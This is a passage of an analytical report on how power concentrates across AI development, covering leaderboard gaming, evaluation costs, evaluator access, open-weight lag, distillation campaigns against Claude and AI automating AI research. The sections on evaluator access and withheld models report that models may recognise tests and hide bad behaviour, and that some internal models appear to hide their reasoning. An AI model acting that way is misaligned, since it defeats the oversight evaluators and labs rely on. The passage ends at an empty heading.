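Epoch AI has since adopted different terms for some of its newer work. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection. Anyone can read these problems, and Epoch AI sells everyone access to the solution-checking programs on the same terms. But OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original benchmark.

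### Unequal access to a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, deals with contamination by having its users ask new questions. A user sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with much the same formula that labs use to train reward models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested several unnamed versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 and Google tested 10, while academic labs tested none.

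Publishing only the best score is misleading because scores depend partly on luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the site's operator, LMArena, objects that such scores are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a company can exploit this margin by submitting many copies. If the margin is 20 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

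LMArena has a better argument that the advantage fades. The luck averages out as new users vote on the released model, and LMArena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give larger figures, but these come from a simulation and are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena points out that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose.

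The study also found that a few companies received much of the data. Whenever a model takes part in a comparison, its developer can collect the user's question.

| Models | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| Other proprietary developers | 21.8% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open models | 8.9% |

LMArena said the study undercounted open models, which by LMArena's count had 40.9% of the comparisons. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models to call open.

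Singh and colleagues tested whether the data is useful by training otherwise similar models on different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mixture from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions resembling those on the site. LMArena objects that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The data also did little to improve performance on other tasks, which suggests that it mostly helps a model do well on this kind of test.

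Both sides have commercial interests. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was planning to sell evaluation services to AI companies.

LMArena denied favouring large labs and said that any provider could test as many versions as the site had room for, but it did change some of its practices. Under its policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new users have voted. It also publishes a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site silently stopped showing 205 models, while officially listing only 47 as retired.

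Companies can still test many versions of a model privately and withdraw those that do badly. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. Every developer can test privately under the present rules, but a company with dozens of versions benefits more than a university with one.

### The cost of running tests

Testing AI agents is expensive because the model may read files, run programs and correct its mistakes many times before it finishes a task. *EarlyEval* (2026), *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) and *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) give recent costs, and Epoch AI gives costs for its Erdős problems.

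| Test | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming), one pass | Several hundred dollars | *EarlyEval* |
| Eight agent benchmarks, one agent | Median of about $800 | *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* |
| GAIA (general assistance), one run of a frontier model | Up to $2,829 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one model | About $20,000 | Epoch AI |
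| Nine agent benchmarks, nine models | About $40,000 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |

These costs are for testing once. A researcher who wants to measure how much the results vary, or to compare several agent setups, has to pay them many times.

The result can also depend on the tester's budget. With up to $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, raising its total to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. An independent tester with little money may therefore underestimate what a model can do, while its developer can pay for more attempts.

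*The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that testing costs shut out academics and have led to the rise of private firms such as Artificial Analysis. But testing is still much cheaper than frontier training. At 2025 contract prices, $20,000 would rent about one and a half H100s for a year.

Writing tests and running them on released models both have a low risk of centralization, because dozens of universities, non-profits and companies can do each. The risk of closed-sourcing is medium for writing tests. Authors often hide their questions, but others can write substitutes. That risk is low for running tests, because outsiders can publish their results and others can repeat the tests for as long as the model is available.

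### When a model is retired

Many researchers outside the labs depend on closed models for their experiments. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. A language model was used to identify the models each paper used, and its results were 94.6% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers.

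Of the papers published since 2023, 47.8% used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those that did, 95% used OpenAI's models, 23% used Google's and 16% used Anthropic's. Many used models from more than one company.

By June 2026, providers had deprecated (marked for retirement) at least one model version used in 71.6% of the closed-model papers, and had already shut down at least one used in 34.3%. In 1,348 papers, none of the closed models used from the three companies was still available.

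Other researchers cannot rerun an experiment on a model that no longer exists. For example, if a 2023 paper reported that GPT-4 failed a reasoning test and a newer model passes it, readers cannot tell whether models have improved or the original experiment was flawed. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version, so researchers often don't know which model they would need. Dong and colleagues cite a study that tried to reproduce 85 papers that relied on OpenAI's models and could not fully reproduce any.

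Open weights avoid this problem because a downloaded copy of a model keeps working after its developer stops supporting it. More than half of the papers since 2023 used at least one open-weight model. But the most popular sizes were 7 and 8 billion parameters, so most of the experiments that others can repeat indefinitely used models far smaller than those at the frontier.

### What evaluators need to see

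Testing a finished model may not reveal how it behaves when nobody is testing it. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026) summarizes a TechCrunch report in which evaluators warned that models are getting better at recognizing tests and may hide bad behaviour during them. The evaluators therefore want to examine models throughout training.

Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, told TechCrunch that such access would let evaluators compare checkpoints to find out when a worrying behaviour began, inspect the practice environments to see what they reward, and read the logs to verify a company's claims. Alexander Meinke of the evaluation group Apollo Research wants companies to be able to say whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. For now, the public has to trust companies to look for such behaviour and report it honestly.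 Freedman and Hadfield (2026) similarly point out that the public learned about hacking incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the summer of 2026 only because the companies disclosed them.

The same material contains many of the lab's trade secrets. A practice environment shows which skills the lab is training and how it scores them. A series of checkpoints shows how well a training method worked, and the logs may record methods that failed. Labs withhold all of this from rivals, so they have reason to worry about anyone who sees it. An evaluator that tests only the released model is much less of a threat, because it sees little that a paying customer could not.

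The more an evaluator needs to know to judge a model's risks, the more it could reveal to a competitor. Secrecy about data, experiments and training recipes therefore extends to evaluation.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Within days, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

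Both companies were less generous in private negotiations, where they sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that information a lab considers secret can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to arguments and redactions.

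Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports the companies' responses. Anthropic said the account did not apply to all its work with evaluators, and that those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports at first. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

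Evaluators can criticize a lab that has given them private information. METR used unpublished material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Readers could see that METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning, but they could not check the private evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment in October left readers with even less information.

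Embedded evaluators also need money and access, and the lab often provides both. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. An evaluator that hopes for more such work has a reason to avoid offending its client, even if the contract lets it publish freely.

Banning evaluators from working for two labs at once would reduce the risk of leaks but make evaluators scarcer. Five labs would need five separate teams, and a team that had seen inside only one lab could not compare its safety practices with those of others. People already disagree about which evaluators to trust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

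An industry testing body could give evaluators work that does not depend on one client. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. The leading labs would still have a lot of influence over such a body if they paid for it and chose its rules.

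### Government testers

A company may be more willing to show its secrets to a government than to a rival lab, because a government has less reason to copy a training method. The US government's testers work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. According to Tech Policy Press, the centre relied on voluntary agreements with developers under its earlier name.

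A company can refuse a safety institute's request to review its model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The article describes fears in Britain that only the US government would be able to review frontier models.

Government testers may also be independent of the labs but not of politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Semafor reports that the administration has refused to publish its framework for reviewing models before release, so the public cannot easily judge how the government uses its access.

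Examining unreleased models rates high for centralization because only the lab that built a model and the few evaluators it admits can do the work, however many others have the skills. It also rates high for closed-sourcing because labs can withhold both the evidence and the results, and outsiders cannot repeat the examination. The closed-sourcing rating would fall to medium if evaluators gained a firm right to publish their conclusions about models from most frontier labs, even if they had to omit details of training methods.

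## Release and access to finished models

A lab's decision about who may use a finished model also affects its competitors, because they can use a released model to train their own.

### From full release to internal use

Each level of access lets outsiders study and build different things.

| Access | Example | What outsiders can study | What they can build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | K2-Horizon | The model, its data and its training | New models, starting from any published checkpoint |
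| Open weights | Kimi K3 | The model's internal workings | Altered versions on their own machines |
| Paid access | Claude Fable 5.2 | Its answers to their questions | Products that depend on the developer's servers |
| Selected customers | Claude Mythos Preview | What the chosen users and testers report | Nothing, unless the developer admits them |
| Internal use | Labs' research models | What the developer announces | Nothing |

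Licences blur these categories. For example, Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5 as having unrestricted open weights, while Google's Gemma 4 has limits on its use.

Researchers can do much less with paid access to a model than with its weights. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), US government testers downloaded the model and ran it on servers they controlled, but they could reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only through cloud services. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that some safety research is impossible without weights.

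A researcher who notices a strange behavior in Kimi K3 can look inside the model for the mechanism behind it. With a fully open model such as K2-Horizon, the researcher could also search the training data for the cause and retrain from a checkpoint to test an explanation.

### How far open weights trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. The apparent widening is slight, and the two averages cover different periods. The earlier one starts in January 2023, while the later one covers only January to May 2026.

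To calculate the lag for each date, Epoch AI takes the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and finds the last day on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counts the days since then and averages the results over the whole period.

The measured lag between open and closed models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it wins in as few as 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead requires the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which had come out the previous November. By late May, Kimi K2.6 was therefore more than six months behind on the stricter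 test.

The difference in scores supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. Open models take roughly four months to become hard to distinguish from a closed model on the available tests, and another two or three to match its score.

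Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests. CAISI's programming results fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap may be wider on the private test because that test is harder, but developers also can't practise for it.

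Several other measurements fall in the same range. The last one in the table comes from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research on the subject.

| Measurement in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, general ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, assembling furniture from photographs | About 7 months |

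AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each test a particular skill, but nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap in cyber capabilities therefore narrowed, while the gap in general capabilities measured by Epoch AI widened slightly.

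Kimi K3's release in July cast doubt on these estimates. American officials and AI executives had taken comfort in a supposed lead of six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 beat every other model in a ranking of website design based on people's preferences. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%, as The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *On Kimi K3* that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Those models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

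*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era, and in the agent era Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The paper concludes that the time halves with each era.

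That trend is based on three points, and the result depends on which model is chosen as the start of an era. If agents start with GPT-5.2, the time was six months. Cloutier and colleagues also say that K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but that they still prefer Fable for their own work.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation may help explain why the lag is so short. A lab that distils a rival's model goes through four steps:

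1. It writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as debugging.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers along with any visible reasoning.
3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, on the remaining answers, as it would on demonstrations by human experts.

Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Those probabilities contain more information than the text the teacher generates, but a rival's customers usually see only the text.

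DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it used its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and a science test, GPQA.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
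| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91% of R1's score on AIME and takes up about a twentieth of the memory of R1, which has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest student remained good at MATH but got barely a third of the GPQA questions right, compared with the quarter it would have gotten by guessing. Small models can learn how to work through problems more easily than they can store a lot of knowledge.

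DeepSeek trained the students on only 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. One pass over that data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations for the 32-billion-parameter student. At the efficiency Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3, a single H100 could do this in about a month, for roughly $1,000 at 2025 contract prices. Buying 4 billion tokens from a closed lab at $15 per million would cost $60,000. Pretraining the student costs far more, but Alibaba had already done that and published the weights.

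Results on a few tests exaggerate the benefit of distillation. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on MATH, so the estimated saving depends largely on the test. For a wider range of abilities, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation reduced the compute needed to match the leader by a factor of four, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would have 40% of what it needed.

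### The accusations against three Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, in breach of its terms.

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis and vision |
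| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and the grading of answers |

Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make good training text. It also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so that Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

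Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from 10 million exchanges, assuming about 10,000 tokens in each. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Even at $15 per million tokens, the text would have cost $1.5 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spent on research and development compute in the year to September 2025. By the same estimate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained only 1.5 billion tokens, which could have helped with particular skills but would hardly account for a whole model.

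Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic has an interest in attributing the labs' progress to copying, because it competes with them and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines.

Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models through distillation. Nathan Lambert, who used to train Ai2's Olmo models, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that distillation contributed at most a relatively small amount to Moonshot's K3. K3 was very close to the frontier and included architectural changes that nobody could have copied from Claude's answers. But those changes don't show where Moonshot got its post-training data, and neither Anthropic nor Lambert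 has measured how good K3 would have been without distillation.

### Making distillation harder

A lab can hide its model's reasoning and show customers only a summary or the final answer. This keeps rivals from getting the text that is most useful for teaching another model to reason, but customers lose a way to check the model's work. Rivals can still train on the final answers, and Anthropic says Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

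Per-account limits are less effective against a rival with thousands of accounts. The 16 million exchanges average fewer than 700 per account, a number a busy programmer might also reach. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers provide access through accounts elsewhere, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

To detect distillation, labs look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or many similar requests for one narrow skill. Anthropic also checks some customers' identities more strictly, shares warning signs with other labs, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for customers. These measures make distillation harder, but a lab can't rule it out while it sells answers to the public.

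### Why companies open or close their weights

Meta's release policy has changed with its market position. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer under outside scrutiny, and improve through other people's work. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it few sales. By April 2026 it had launched the closed model Muse Spark, although Epoch AI reported that Meta planned to eventually release open versions of its new models.

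Alibaba has given away most of its Qwen models since mid-2024 while selling access to the best ones through its cloud business. The free models attract developers, some of whom later become paying customers. But a company can't charge much for a closed model when a competitor gives away one that is as good or better. Days after K3's release, Alibaba announced that Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, would have open weights too.

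DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 had a similar effect on other Chinese labs. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, opened ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Lambert thinks Chinese labs originally published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from companies in the San Francisco area. In a July 2026 speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, committed the country's AI industry to open source.

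Anyone can sell access to an open model, so its developer may lose business to hosting companies. Fireworks, one such company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Investors may become less patient with this. CAISI reports that Z.ai, which listed its shares in January 2026, was worth $65 billion by July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue. Moonshot also plans to go public. Both developers will be under pressure to raise sales, and closing their best models would be one way to do so.

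### Whether open weights reduce concentration

*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) argues that open models do little by themselves to spread power over AI. People can inspect, reuse and adapt an open model, but building one or running it for many users takes computing power, data and labour that a few large companies control. Those companies can also benefit from openness, because outsiders improve their models for free and build products that need their cloud services.

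At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of 35 H100s, which would cost about $400,000 to $490,000 a year to rent at 2025 contract prices. A company could afford that, but most university groups could not. Chips may also become harder to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing three- to fourfold.

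But users can benefit from a model's openness without running it themselves. Any cloud company can offer K3, so customers can switch if one raises its prices. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Smaller models also improve quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a gaming computer matched the frontier within a year.

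Lambert argues that open models make power less concentrated by lowering closed labs' profits and letting more people shape the technology. The loss of profit could also slow progress. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because closed labs would have less money to invest in new models. Lambert accepts this but welcomes the extra time to solve the problems that new capabilities bring.

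Widder and colleagues are right about who can make the next frontier model, since downloading K3 doesn't give anyone the means to train its successor. Their argument is weaker for the use and adaptation of existing models. Cursor and other companies without a frontier lab's resources have post-trained competitive models, and open weights give such companies a starting point.

### Models held back from the public

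In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that selected organizations received the model to secure their software. CAISI found that Mythos Preview completed 57.2% of the possible steps on a test of exploiting flaws in a web browser's code, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2.

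Withholding one model has limited effect if competitors sell similar ones. GPT-5.5, which is available to paying customers, did about as well as Mythos Preview on another set of hacking problems (70.5% against 65.6%). CAISI switched off some safeguards on both models for these tests, so ordinary customers could not have used all of GPT-5.5's ability. In June, a senior AISI official said open models could soon have cyber abilities similar to those of Mythos (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

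Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public on 9 June. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the public waited 114 days for a model of that class. The wait for GPT-4 was 218 days.

Some of the newest models may never be released. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have been difficult to control in internal tests, and some appear to hide their reasoning. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some want to stop training new ones.

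OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As a middle course, a company can let the public buy products for particular fields, such as mathematics, without giving full access to the underlying model.

### Government control over releases

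In 2026 the US government also began to influence which models companies released. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. Officials went much further than this, as Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which remained unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

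Officials have less control over open weights once people have downloaded them. As of August, the framework reportedly didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested testing all powerful models, open or closed, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

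The administration has considered restricting Chinese models in particular. Lambert quotes an Axios report that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Such rules would mostly affect law-abiding American companies, since people elsewhere could still download the weights.

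### How withholding could lengthen the lag

Rivals need to query a model to distil it. If the leading labs sold only their second-best models, other labs could distil only those and would fall further behind the best models. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model suggests that access to the latest release is valuable.

The effect depends on how much distillation contributes now. Suppose it lets followers reach a given level with a third of the compute they would otherwise need. The middle estimate in the discussion of training recipes is that better methods raise efficiency sixfold a year. At that rate, a threefold saving equals about seven months of progress, so followers who lost access to distillation could go from about six months behind to more than a year behind. If Lambert is right that distillation contributed little to K3, the gap would grow much less.

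Published estimates would probably not show open models falling further behind labs' internal models, because Epoch AI's index leaves out unreleased models. Open models could appear to stay four months behind the best released models while the gap to the best internal ones doubled.

Withholding a model is also expensive for the lab. Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue to pay for their compute, and customers may leave for a competitor that sells a better model. Distillers can switch to that competitor's model too. A longer lag is therefore more likely if all the leading labs withhold their models at once, whether because they share safety concerns or because the government requires it.

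Release rates medium for centralization because only organizations that have a frontier model can decide how to release it, and Lambert's July ranking of the strongest models includes eight developers. It also rates medium for closure because the leading American labs keep their weights secret, but Chinese labs publish models that reach similar ability within about half a year. The closure rating could rise to high faster than any other stage's rating if a few Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, or if the leading American labs kept their best models to themselves.

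## AI systems that do AI research

A lab can use its best model to help develop the next one. The model can write training code, run experiments, build practice tasks and look for faults in other models. A lab with better finished models may therefore move faster through several earlier stages, which helps it build a better model and start the next round further ahead. This intelligence feedback loop was mostly a theoretical possibility when Korinek and Vipra described it in 2024, but by 2026 Anthropic was trying to measure it.

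### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code and running the training. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

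Research means deciding which experiments to run and how to interpret the results. Claude is very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

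Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

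Claude's judgment is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, and an earlier model's suggestion 51% of the time. This shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

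In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the figure depends on how accurately they identify who led a piece of work. Claude's share of the progress could also be smaller than its share of the work, because people may have kept the parts that matter most.

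### From faster coding to faster progress

Researchers who produce eight times as much code become less than eight times as productive, because they do more than write code. Kwa assumes that they used to spend about half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the rest. Under a simple model of how coding and other work combine, their output then rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. AI systems may also write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers using AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines, and correcting for that lowers the gain to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is a 2.5-fold gain.

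Speeding up researchers speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. Greenblatt's formula for research progress implies that researchers who worked 2.8 times as fast with the same compute would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. Estimates of what it would take to double the pace of progress vary widely.

| Estimate | How much faster researchers must work | What doubles |
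|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5× | Research and development |
| Greenblatt | About 5× | Overall AI progress |
| Cotra | About 10× | Overall AI progress, after several months at the faster pace |
| Anthropic, as Greenblatt reads it | About 40× | Overall AI progress |

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, gives a higher figure than Kwa because larger training runs also contribute to overall progress, and faster researchers don't speed those up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that useful ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so they have to keep getting faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that they would need a four- to ninefold speed-up at the start and perhaps tenfold by now.

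### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most thorough outside attempt to measure the feedback. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

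Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

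The estimate also depends on which models METR counts. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos rather than a lasting change in the rate. The newer internal models make a lasting change more likely. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Another is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so the lower figure would understate Anthropic's progress.

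METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but with AI they could try far more ideas.

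Staff opinions are a weak basis for the 80% figure. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a 2025 METR trial, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found median reported gains of 3x in speed but only 1.4x to 2x in the value of their work. Much of METR's other evidence for the 80% figure is not public.

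### What Anthropic redacted

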